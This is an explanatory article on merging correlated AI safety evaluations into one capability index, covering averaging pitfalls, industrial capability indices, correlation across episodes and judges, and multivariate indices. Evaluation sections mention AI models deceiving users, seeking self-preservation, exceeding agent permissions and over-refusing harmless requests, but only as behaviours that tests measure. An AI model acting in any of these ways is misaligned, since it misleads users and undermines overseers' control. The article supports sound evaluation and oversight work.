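# Combining correlated safety evaluations into one capability index, and whether it holds under distribution shift

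## What is a capability index, and why not simply average the pass rates?

A capability index is a number that compares the results of a process with the limits those results have to meet. Manufacturers use one to judge whether a machine or production line can hold its tolerances. The index rises when the results lie closer together or move away from the nearest limit, and a higher value means fewer faulty parts. Statisticians have also built versions that cover several requirements at once. These may be useful for artificial intelligence, where developers and outside testers test a system with a suite of safety evaluations. One evaluation may test whether the system refuses to help with a crime, another whether an agent (a system that acts through software tools) keeps to the permissions its user gave it. Each yields a pass rate, the share of trials in which the system behaved as required.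 People who have to approve, buy or regulate the system often want one figure for the whole suite, and the simplest is the average pass rate.

### What an average leaves out

Take two invented models, each of which must reach at least 0.90 on every one of three evaluations.

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.927 | 0.80 |
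| Model B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.927 | 0.92 |

Model A misses the limit on the third evaluation by ten points, failing one trial in five. Model B exceeds all three limits by two or three points. The averages alone give no reason to prefer either model.

The problem with averaging the pass rates is that high scores compensate for low ones. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a manual for building country rankings and similar scores, explains that in a linear average a surplus in one dimension offsets a deficit in another at a constant rate. Model A's six-point lead on each of the first two evaluations therefore exactly offsets its twelve-point shortfall on the last.

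Changing the weights does not fix this, and some weights make it worse. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, model A scores 0.952 and model B 0.928, so model A ranks first even though it fails a requirement. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that a weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on a critical dimension. Lonkar instead proposes acceptance gates, which are fixed limits on critical errors that a system must meet however well it scores elsewhere. The paper is theoretical and tests no system. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises low values somewhat more, and the handbook recommends it when the designer wants high scores to offset low ones less. It gives 0.922 for model A and 0.927 for model B, which ranks them correctly but gives little warning that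 model A fails a requirement.

Equal weights are also a choice. If evaluations 1 and 2 are near-copies, such as the same harmful requests in different wording, the average counts model A's one strength twice. The handbook calls this double counting, but warns that two highly correlated measures can still capture different things. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes another difficulty, specific to AI safety. A system can err by refusing harmless requests or by granting harmful ones, and anyone who merges the two error rates is assuming how serious one kind of error is relative to the other and how common harmful requests are.

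Averaging is common practice. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, weights six benchmarks equally in its overall score, although they range from 289 to 2,653 examples. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a language model for content safety, also reports arithmetic means, and for one benchmark adds a second mean that omits the spam category. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models and averages their scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, but leaves safety out of the average because safety violations are tail events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

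The obvious remedy is to report the lowest score, which separates model A (0.80) from model B (0.92) at once. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) does this with a measure of how far an auditor can reconstruct an agent's decision from the records. If one necessary property is missing, the claim fails however complete the rest may be, so the minimum is the headline figure. The paper still treats the full list of eight property scores as its primary result, and that seems wise, because a minimum throws away a good deal:

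- Scores of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.92 have the same minimum as scores of 0.92, 0.999 and 0.999, though the second system fails far less often.
- Requirements can differ. A score of 0.92 where 0.90 is enough is acceptable, and a score of 0.97 where the task demands 0.99 is not, yet the minimum picks out the 0.92.
- The minimum carries no information about how the evaluations vary together. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, work this out for a composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. Unless two components nearly tie for lowest, the sampling error of the minimum is, to a first approximation, just the error of the lowest component, whatever the correlations.

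Subtracting each limit from its pass rate would account for the unequal requirements, but not for how much the results vary. A margin of two points is ample if the results barely change from one batch of trials to the next, but very small if they vary by five points. A capability index therefore expresses the margin in units of the spread.

### The index for one measurement

Suppose a lathe turns steel shafts, and a shaft fits its bearing only if its diameter lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. These are specification limits, the lowest and highest acceptable values of a measured result, set before testing. A shaft outside them is a case of nonconformance, the failure of a unit to meet at least one of its requirements. Write μ for the mean diameter and σ for the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The oldest index, which Saha and Maiti (2015), in *Trends and Practices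 in Process Capability Studies*, trace to Juran in 1974, divides the width of the permitted range by six standard deviations:

$$C_p = \frac{U - L}{6\sigma}$$

Six is the customary figure because, in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, three standard deviations on either side of the mean take in 99.73% of the results. $C_p$ takes no account of where the mean lies. A lathe could turn very uniform shafts, all of them too thick, and still have an excellent $C_p$. Kane's index of 1986 corrects this by measuring from the mean to the nearer limit:

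$$C_{pk} = \min\left(\frac{U - \mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu - L}{3\sigma}\right)$$

NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives an example with limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. These figures could be hundredths of a millimetre above a shaft's nominal diameter. $C_p$ is 12/12, or 1.0. Dividing the mean's distance from each limit by three standard deviations gives 4/6, or 0.67, for the upper limit and 8/6, or 1.33, for the lower. $C_{pk}$ is the smaller of the two, 0.67. The lathe is precise enough for the job but off centre. If the operator moved the mean to 14, both indices would equal 1.0 and, assuming a normal distribution, the share of bad shafts would fall from about 2.3% to 0.27%.

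A pass rate needs no upper limit because higher is better. Only the lower half of the formula applies, so the index is (μ − L)/3σ.

The meaning of a capability index depends on how its limits were set. Ideally the limits follow from the user's needs, but *Benefits and Challenges of Process Capability Metrics* (Scherder, Crichton and colleagues, 2023) describes how drug manufacturers often cannot translate a patient's needs into a numerical range. Instead, they set the limits at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations of their own early batches. An index computed against such limits cannot rise much above 1, because the manufacturers have fitted the limits to the process. A developer who based the required pass rate on a safety evaluation on the previous model's results would have the same problem. The index would show whether the new model resembles the old one, but not whether either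 is safe enough.

### Why the process has to be stable

Both formulas treat the lathe's μ and σ as fixed. That is reasonable only if the lathe is in statistical control, meaning that its results vary only by stable chance causes, so past data describe future results. Walter Shewhart, the inventor of the control chart, wrote in a 1931 definition quoted in Pyzdek's *Statistical Process Control* that a phenomenon is under control when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. Prediction here means being able to state, at least roughly, the probability that a result will fall within given limits, which is what someone who relies on an index wants to know.

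The standards body ASTM distinguishes common causes of variation, which are inherent in the process, from special causes, such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of steel. Engineers have to find and remove the special causes before measuring capability, because only the remaining variation describes the capability of the process. Saha and Maiti report general agreement that nobody should use an index until the process is under control.

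Scherder and colleagues give the example of a pharmaceutical process whose results drifted and jumped over time. The standard deviation of all the data included the jumps, so it was too large for any one stretch of production, and it gave an index of 0.89. The standard deviation between neighbouring results was too small for the process as a whole because it left the jumps out. They consider the risk prediction from such data unreliable. A larger sample of the same drifting process would not have fixed this.

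For an AI system, the corresponding worry is distribution shift, which means any difference between testing and deployment in the cases the system encounters or in how it behaves on them. A change of users or an update to the model can cause it, but the formula for $C_{pk}$ has no term for either change.

### From an index to a failure rate

If the results follow a normal distribution and only one limit applies, the index converts directly into a share of failures. Let q be the probability that a result falls beyond the limit, and let z be the normal quantile of 1 − q, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the limit. The index divides that distance by three standard deviations, so

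$$C = \frac{z}{3}, \qquad q = 1 - \Phi(3C)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table follows by calculation.

| Index C | Standard deviations to the limit | Failures per million | Equivalent pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.28 | 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 22,750 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,350 | 0.99865 |
| 4/3 | 4 | about 32 | 0.99997 |
| 5/3 | 5 | about 0.29 | 0.9999997 |

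Published tables often show twice these failure rates. NIST, for instance, lists 0.27% for an index of 1 and 64 per million for 1.33, because it counts failures beyond two limits on a centred process.

Industrial customers commonly require an index of at least 1.33, and *Process capability*, a textbook chapter, gives 1.67 or more as the usual requirement for health and safety-critical uses. The pass rates in the example of models A and B correspond to indices far below both thresholds, since even a pass rate of 0.99 gives an index of only 0.78.

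Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, show that a modest error in the estimated spread produces a much larger relative error in the failure rate, and that the effect grows with the index. For example, the formula converts an index of 4/3 to 32 failures per million. If the true spread is 5% wider than the estimate, the index drops only to 1.27, but the failure rate more than doubles, to about 70 per million. In absolute terms, the failure rate changes most when the index is low. In Scherder and colleagues' table, the failure share falls from 6.68% to 3.59% as the index goes from 0.5 to 0.6, while above 1.33 hardly any failures remain.

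Drift in the mean does more damage than either. If tool wear moves the mean 1.5 standard deviations towards the limit in a process with an index of 4/3, failures rise from 32 to about 6,200 per million, but the recorded index remains 4/3.

All of this assumes a normal distribution, and Saha and Maiti question why every measurement from a good process should follow one. NIST suggests transforming the data, or replacing the six standard deviations with the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles, which would equal six standard deviations if the data were normal. Neither fix helps much when a trial's raw result is pass or fail, and Saha and Maiti point out that the standard indices do not suit such discrete results. One alternative is to reverse the conversion, starting from an observed failure rate and reporting the matching index. Statisticians have defined an index this way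 for the share of units that fail any requirement.

Averaging is still unsafe on the index scale. Converted one at a time, model A's pass rates become 0.78, 0.78 and 0.28, which average 0.61. Model B's become 0.49, 0.49 and 0.47, which average 0.48. The limit of 0.90 becomes 0.43. Model A still misses it on the third evaluation but now beats model B comfortably on average. The index scale stretches the differences among high pass rates, so high scores on two evaluations can offset an even worse failure on the third than before.

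### The other meaning of "capability"

A dictionary defines capability as the ability to carry out a task. AI researchers use the word in roughly that sense for what an AI system can do, such as write software or find a security hole, though "model capability" is a better term for this. In quality control, the word has a narrower sense and, according to ASTM, commonly refers to the proportion of output that falls within specification.

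A capability index and model capability can move in opposite directions. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence for the European Union's code of practice on AI, lets users combine a safety score s with a measure c of model capability, both out of 100, by the formula $s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$, where w sets the weight on model capability. With w = 0.5 and a safety score of 90, a system with a model capability of 30 gets 79, and one with 50 gets 67. The formula treats more model capability as more risk, whereas in a factory a higher capability index is always better. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat reliability as independent of raw model capability, so a very capable system can be erratic and a limited one can be dependable at the few things it does.

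### Uses on AI systems so far

Researchers have begun to apply industrial capability indices to AI, but not yet to combine several safety evaluations. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) adapts $C_{pk}$ to AI products. It applies the index to one measure of correctness at a time, for a system that estimates cargo space from images and another that detects card fraud.

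*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a different standard for agents built on language models, a target of 3.4 defects per million. The paper describes this as the rate of defects more than six standard deviations from the mean, but a normal distribution puts only about 0.002 per million that far out, counting both sides. The 3.4 figure comes from the industrial custom of allowing the mean to drift by 1.5 standard deviations, so the target already includes an allowance for instability. The paper also multiplies the success rates of separate steps on the assumption that they fail independently, which correlated evaluations call into question.

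Sokolov and colleagues come closest in how they handle correlation, since they estimate how the errors of several trust measures vary together before combining them. However, their compliance score is not a capability index because it does not divide the margin over a limit by the spread of the process. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a capability index for a suite of AI safety evaluations. The case for or against one therefore rests largely on statistical reasoning, which recent data on how such evaluations correlate can only partly test.

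## What is one unit, and across what are the evaluations correlated?

A factory might measure the diameter, length and hardness of its shafts and record the results in a table with one row per shaft and one column per measurement. The correlation between diameter and length describes how the two vary together from shaft to shaft. The shaft is the unit, meaning the thing on which all the measurements are made. LIMSWiki's encyclopedia article *Multivariate statistics* explains that the field typically works with data of this kind.

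A suite of safety evaluations seldom produces such a table. A request for help with a burglary belongs to the refusal test, a simulated office where an agent could overstep its permissions belongs to another test, and neither case has a result on both. People still call the evaluations correlated, but they can mean any of these:

- **Correlation across models.** Do models that pass one evaluation more often also pass the other more often?
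- **Correlation across episodes.** An episode is one run of the system on one task or conversation. Do a single model's failures on two requirements fall on the same episodes?
- **Correlation between sampling errors.** A finite test only estimates a pass rate. When the estimate for one evaluation comes out too high, does the estimate for the other tend to come out too high as well?

### Correlation across models

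The correlation across models can be calculated from a leaderboard, since the calculation needs only each model's pass rate on each evaluation. Suppose half of all models fail each of two tests 2% of the time, and the other half fail each 10% of the time. Every model has the same failure rate on both tests, so the correlation across models is exactly 1.

If each model's failures on the two tests are independent, a model from the better half fails both 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and a model from the worse half fails both 1% of the time. If each model's failures always coincide, the figures are 2% and 10%, and if they never coincide, both are zero. The leaderboard is the same in every case, so we can't tell from it how often a given model fails both tests. Conversely, if every model failed each test 2% of the time, there would be no differences between models to correlate, even if each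 model's failures fell on exactly the same episodes.

Pooling the episodes of all the models doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled failures can be correlated even when no single model's are. With equal numbers of episodes from each model and independent failures within each, 6% of the pooled episodes fail each test and 0.52% fail both. Independence in the pool would give 0.36%, so there is a slight correlation of about 0.03. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* derives the general result for human subjects, which is that the covariance in a one-off survey mixes differences between people with variation within each person, and that the survey alone cannot separate them.

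The correlation between people can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example that faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, but negatively within a few individuals. The same could happen with AI. Better-trained models might refuse more harmful requests and accept more harmless ones, while stricter instructions to any one model would make it refuse more of both.

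The correlation across models also depends on which models are in the sample. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average rank correlation between subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the analysis removed the effect of model size. A leaderboard that mixes small and large models will therefore probably show stronger correlations than one with models of similar size.

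### Correlation across episodes

To find out whether failures coincide, a tester needs the results of both evaluations for the same episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, records for each episode whether the robot completed its task and whether it committed a serious safety violation. Each episode is therefore a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. The overall success and violation rates alone would not determine the share of each outcome. If a robot succeeds in 80% of episodes and commits a violation in 10%, the share of safe successes could be anything from 70% to 80%.

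A single conversation can also receive several scores. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an auditing tool in which one AI model draws the tested model into a scenario and another judges the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Another Anthropic tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios for a single behaviour to quantify how often it occurs. Bloom is suited to measuring a precise failure rate for one requirement, but separate Bloom suites would not show which failures coincide. Testers can already record matched results in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by attaching several named scores to one sample.

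However, an episode that records 36 scores has not necessarily tested 36 things. Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the scenarios are not designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The way a tester divides up the scenarios can also make a correlation negative by itself. Suppose half the episodes tempt a model only to deceive, the other half tempt it only to exceed its permissions, and it gives in 10% of the time in each half. It then fails each requirement in 5% of all episodes and never fails both in the same episode, which gives a correlation of about −0.05.

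The judge can distort the result in the other direction. A halo effect occurs when a judge's general impression influences ratings that ought to be separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this in language models that grade essays. After accounting for real quality, the remaining correlation between traits averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge. The raw correlations were higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, mainly because good essays tend to be good in several ways. The exact size of the halo is uncertain, since the same human raters scored 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. A halo in a safety judge would make failures seem to coincide more often than they do. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges rate one criterion at a time in its main runs. A safety tester could do the same but would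 need more calls to the judge.

Correlation coefficients are also hard to read when failures are rare. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that pass rates far from 50% limit how high the correlation between pass-or-fail results can be. If a model fails one requirement 2% of the time and another 10% of the time, the maximum correlation is 0.43. A correlation of 0.40 would then mean that about 94% of the rarer failures coincide with the more common ones, even though 0.40 looks moderate. Reporting the share of episodes that fail both requirements is clearer.

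### Correlation between sampling errors

Suppose a model goes through n independent episodes and a judge scores each one on both requirements. Let f₁ and f₂ be the true failure rates and f₁₂ the share of episodes that fail both. The errors in the two estimated rates then have the covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat f_1, \hat f_2) = \frac{f_{12} - f_1 f_2}{n}$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors cancels n, so the sampling errors have the same correlation as the failures. If 10% of episodes fail each requirement and 5% fail both, this correlation is 0.44. If the tester had drawn separate episodes for each requirement, the sampling errors would be uncorrelated, no matter how often the two failures occur together in an episode.

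Putting a margin of error around a combined score requires this correlation, which Sokolov and colleagues estimate for their compliance score. It shows how precisely the tester knows the pass rates. It also describes joint failure, but only in a matched design.

A shared judge adds an error that more episodes do not reduce. If the judge is too lenient towards a particular system, every pass rate it produces for that system will be too high. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits each score into contributions from the system, the item, the judge, the run and their combinations. Averaging over more items shrinks the contributions that involve items, but not the one that depends only on the system and the judge. The paper uses three runs for each combination of system, item and judge, because a single run cannot separate run-to-run noise from an effect specific to that combination.

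The choice of judge affects some scores more than others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models rated the same calls. Differences between the calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 13% in integrity scores. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges' ratings are correlated. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation between judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on another, and calculated that even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges on the first two and 1.4 on the third.

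*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "correlated" in another sense. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. The rate is relevant to choosing a panel of judges, but it compares two models on one test rather than one model on two requirements.

### Which unit suits a decision about one model?

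| Unit | What each row of data holds | Can a release decision about one model rest on it? | Matched design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | A verdict on every requirement for one run | Yes, if the episodes resemble deployment | Every episode tests every requirement |
| Configuration of one system | A pass rate on every evaluation under the same settings | Yes, if the configurations represent those in use | Every evaluation runs under every configuration |
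| Model in a population | A pass rate on every evaluation for one model | No, except as background | Every model takes every evaluation under the same conditions |

The episode is the closest equivalent of the shaft. By using it as the unit, a tester can count how often a user would meet any failure, or several at once. But some requirements do not arise in the same episode. A chatbot conversation about a burglary involves no permissions that an agent could exceed, and a scenario contrived to test both requirements might not resemble actual use. For such a pair, a joint failure within an episode has no practical meaning.

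Repeated runs of one task should not be counted as separate cases. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 tasks in none. If every run had been an independent trial with a 68% chance of success, one would expect about 7 tasks with eight successes and almost none with eight failures. The 1,200 runs therefore provide much less information about new tasks than one run on each of 1,200 different tasks would.

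*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on questions about simple tables than on questions about logical validity, but their results varied more from question to question. In a safety test, the same pass rate could come from a few requests that nearly always get through or from many that occasionally do, and these call for different remedies.

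A configuration is one combination of settings, such as the random seed, the wording of the prompts, the tools and the language. Three languages, four wordings, two sets of tools and five seeds make 120 configurations. Running the whole suite under each one produces a table of 120 rows with a pass rate in every column. This table suits a capability index better than single episodes do, because each entry is a rate rather than a single pass or fail. It also works for requirements that never appear in the same conversation.

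Deciding which configurations belong in the table is difficult. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity (its version, architecture and parameters) from its operational context, which includes settings, tools and the computing budget. If the developer will release the system with one fixed set of tools, varying the tools adds spread that no user will encounter. The table can also omit spread that users will encounter, for example when it covers three languages and they write in 40.

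Configurations are also not random draws from a stable process. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a change of wording, settings or context shifts an AI system's results systematically. They write the score on item i as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

where θ is the quantity the tester wants to know, s, r and g are the shifts due to the wording, the settings and the context, and ε is random noise. The σ in a capability index over configurations would therefore partly reflect the tester's choices. Adding two languages that the model handles badly would widen the spread and lower the index, although the model had not changed.

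A new configuration does not necessarily produce new failures, either. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested a robot agent with two different control policies. Both configurations failed largely on the same tasks, but the point of failure changed. With one policy, the robot lost its object 58 times while the agent itself was lifting and carrying it, and 37 times while the policy was in control. With the other policy, the counts were 42 and 53.

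A fully crossed design, in which every configuration meets every evaluation, lets the tester see where the spread in scores comes from. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimates variances and covariances separately for writers, tasks and raters. The same method could show whether two safety evaluations vary together because of, say, the language or the judge. Some such check is necessary because, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) warns, when a model's results depend mostly on the instrument used, the measurement describes the pairing of model and instrument and not the model.

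If each model is one unit, the sample shows how models differ, but not whether a particular model stays within acceptable limits across episodes or configurations. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* makes a similar criticism of psychologists, who analyse populations when they want to understand individuals. Population data can still help a tester spot evaluations that rank models in the same order, or make a first guess about a model with few results of its own. But a regulator deciding whether to release one model needs data from that model's episodes or configurations.

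### What the score is supposed to measure

Choosing a unit does not settle which cases the score represents or how it combines them. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, include both choices in the definition of a capability. They define an item as a single test case, and a task as a distribution of items together with a judge that turns each output into a result. A model capability is then a summary of the model's results over a stated family of tasks, such as the list of failure rates on all the tasks or the highest failure rate. Without the family and the rule for combining the results, the test has no definite quantity to estimate.

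Their results show that if the family consists of m unrelated environments, the number of test cases required grows in proportion to m, even if the tester wants to know only the worst failure rate. If the environments overlap enough, the same cases can serve several at once, and the number grows far more slowly. Testing from outside generally cannot guarantee that a model is correct on every member of a large structured family, because the errors may all lie in a small part that nobody tested. These results all assume that the tester knows the whole family in advance, which a developer releasing a general-purpose model usually does not.

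If a tester using this framework defines refusing crimes and respecting permissions as separate tasks with separate judges, the two sets of results do not determine how often the model would fail both. To measure that, the tester would have to define a single task whose judge returns both verdicts on the same item.

Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second usually have a wider margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. A safety index meant to apply to future users has to estimate the second, so the tester must be able to describe the population of cases it covers.

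Jo and Wilson add that a score depends on a theory of what is being measured, whether or not the tester states one. An average pass rate treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates an unobserved ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to seven open-source models on eight tasks. The rankings from averages and from item response theory generally agreed, but one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Similarly, a model could refuse 98% of blatantly harmful requests and another 98% of well-disguised ones, and most people would not consider these equal achievements even though the pass rates are the same.

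They also object that a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, and that the same people often write these phrasings, so they are not independent. They suggest using several phrasings per question and a clustered bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their phrasings. An "Evaluation Card" would record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the tester averaged over or held fixed, and whether other theories give similar conclusions.

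Jo and Wilson consider the view that a benchmark needs no such theory as long as it predicts what happens in use. This view has some force for a release decision, because a buyer may care about how often the system fails rather than about any underlying trait. Measuring the share of episodes with a failure requires less theory than estimating "safety" as a single quantity, but someone still has to decide which episodes count and what the judge must treat as a failure.

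## How do the multivariate capability indices work, and what do they assume?

Given a table with one row per unit and one column per requirement, a tester could compute an ordinary index for each column, but a product can be unacceptable even when every index is acceptable. Foster, Barton and colleagues (2005), in *The process-oriented multivariate capability index*, give the example of a part with two independent dimensions, each with an index of 1.0. Each dimension is within its limits on 99.73% of parts, but only 99.46% of parts are within limits on both. With ten such dimensions, the share would be 97.3%. If the dimensions are correlated, the failures overlap and more parts are good on every dimension. A multivariate index tries to account for this overlap in a single number.

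One invented example is enough to compare most of the published indices. Suppose each unit has two normally distributed measurements, each with limits two standard deviations above and below its mean. Each measurement then fails 4.55% of the time, whatever the correlation between them. The any-failure rate, the share of units that fail at least one requirement, is 8.9% if the measurements are independent and about 5.9% if their correlation is 0.95. An index of 1 customarily represents a failure rate of 0.27%, so any sensible index should be well below 1 in both cases.

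### Comparing volumes

When measurements follow a joint normal distribution, the units form a cloud whose contours are ellipses (ellipsoids if there are more than two measurements). In 1993, Taam, Subbaiah and Liddy proposed comparing the size of this cloud with the size of the permitted region:

1. Find the ellipsoid that contains 99.73% of the units.
2. The permitted region is usually a box, so replace it with the largest ellipsoid that is centred on the target and fits inside the box.
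3. Divide the volume of the permitted ellipsoid by the volume of the process ellipsoid.

Pearn, Wang and Yen (2007), in *Multivariate Capability Indices*, give the formula for v measurements as

$$MC_p = \frac{\text{volume of the permitted ellipsoid}}{(\pi\,\chi^2_{v,0.9973})^{v/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}\,/\,\Gamma(v/2+1)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, with the variance of each measurement on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Its determinant |Σ| is small when the cloud is thin. $\chi^2_{v,0.9973}$ is the 99.73rd percentile of a chi-squared distribution with v degrees of freedom, and Γ is the gamma function, which is used to compute volumes in v dimensions.

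In the example, take the standard deviation as 1. The permitted ellipse is a circle of radius 2, with area 4π. The chi-squared percentile for two measurements is 11.83, so the process ellipse has area 11.83π√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The index is therefore

$$MC_p = \frac{4}{11.83\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

which is 0.34 at a correlation of 0, 1.08 at 0.95 and 2.40 at 0.99. Each measurement still fails 4.55% of the time.

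The ratio goes wrong because correlation makes the ellipse of results narrow and slanted, with a smaller area but a greater length, so its ends extend past the tolerance limits. Taam and colleagues had claimed that a process centred on its target with an index of 1 has 99.73% of its results inside the tolerance region. The year after the index appeared, Tang and Barnett (1994), in *Capability Indices for Multivariate Processes*, objected by drawing a narrow ellipse that has exactly the permitted area but crosses the limits. The abstract of *New capability indices for evaluating the performance of multivariate manufacturing processes* (2010) also lists overestimation as a drawback of Taam's indices, and offers corrected versions.

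This matters more for AI evaluations than for shafts, because a halo effect in the judge would make the scores more correlated and thereby raise the volume ratio, even if the model had not changed.

Taam and colleagues also proposed a version that takes account of a mean μ that is off target. It divides $MC_p$ by

$$D = \sqrt{1 + (\mu - T)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - T)}$$

where T is the vector of targets. D equals 1 for a centred process, so this does nothing for the example.

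Another remedy is to report more than one number. Hubele, Shahriari and Cheng proposed a "capability vector" for two measurements in 1991, which Shahriari, Hubele and Lawrence developed further in 1995. The original vector consists of

- the area of the permitted rectangle divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses the process ellipse
- the significance level of a Hotelling T² test (a t test for several means at once) of whether the process is centred on its target
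- an indicator of whether the process rectangle crosses any limit.

In the example, the process rectangle extends 3.44 standard deviations from the mean in each direction regardless of the correlation. Correlation therefore can no longer inflate the area ratio, which stays at 0.34, and the indicator correctly shows that the rectangle crosses the limits. But wide limits on one measurement can still offset tight limits on another. If one measurement had limits 12 standard deviations from the mean and the other had limits only one away, the ratio would be 12/11.83, or 1.01, even though the second measurement failed 32% of the time. Only the indicator would reveal this. The T² component has a different weakness, because with enough units even a trivial distance from the target gives a significance level near zero. Tang and Barnett find the vector sometimes hard to interpret, and *New capability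 indices for evaluating the performance of multivariate manufacturing processes* also criticizes its lack of simplicity.

An ellipse can also greatly understate capability. Kakde, Chaudhuri and Shaw (2018), in *A New Non-parametric Process Capability Index*, tested the capability vector on a boomerang-shaped cloud that lay entirely within its limits. The volume component was 0.974, just below 1, and the indicator showed the process crossing its limits, because an ellipse drawn around a boomerang includes a lot of empty space. For a cloud shaped like two rings, also within the limits, the volume component was 0.656.

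Their own index replaces the ellipse with a flexible boundary, fitted to the data using support vector data description, a machine-learning method for detecting outliers. The program then scatters simulated points evenly through the permitted box, counts how many fall inside the boundary, and divides the total by that count. The result was 19.0 for the boomerang and 9.3 for the rings. Two further components give the distance between the centres of the process and the box, and the share of observed units outside the limits.

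This works well for odd shapes, but the ratio is a poor measure of failure. All the simulated points lie inside the permitted box, so the number inside the boundary can never exceed the total and the ratio can never fall below 1. If half the process drifted out of the box, fewer points would fall inside the boundary and the ratio would go up. The ratio also depends on a bandwidth that sets how tightly the boundary follows the data. In an example with 28 steel sleeves and three diameters, the ratio was above 40. Another component, the share of units outside the limits, does measure failure, but it is just the any-failure rate observed in the sample.

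### Moving the limits

Chen (1994), in *A Multivariate Process Capability Index over a Rectangular Solid Tolerance Zone*, took a different approach. Instead of comparing two volumes, one can ask how far the limits would have to move, all in the same proportion, to contain the required share of units. For measurement i, let $M_i$ be the midpoint between the limits and $d_i$ the distance from the midpoint to either limit. Then $|X_i - M_i|/d_i$ is 0 at the midpoint and 1 at a limit. The largest of these fractions shows how close a unit came to failing, or by how much it failed. With δ as the share of failing units that the customer will tolerate, the index is 1/R, where R satisfies

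$$P\left[\max_i \frac{|X_i - M_i|}{d_i} \le R\right] = 1 - \delta$$

If R is 0.8, the limits could shrink to 80% of their width and still hold enough units, so the index is 1.25. If R is 1.25, the limits would have to widen by 25% to hold enough units, so the index is 0.8.

With δ at 0.27%, the index in the running example is 0.62 at a correlation of 0 and 0.64 at a correlation of 0.95. Correlation raises the index only as far as the overlap between failures justifies, so the index cannot exceed 0.67, the ordinary index of either measurement alone. Unlike the volume ratio, this index is at least 1 exactly when the any-failure rate is at most δ. González and Sánchez (2009), in *Capability indices and nonconforming proportion in univariate and multivariate processes*, complain that for some published indices, a value above 1 does not guarantee that the failure rate is below the standard 0.27%.

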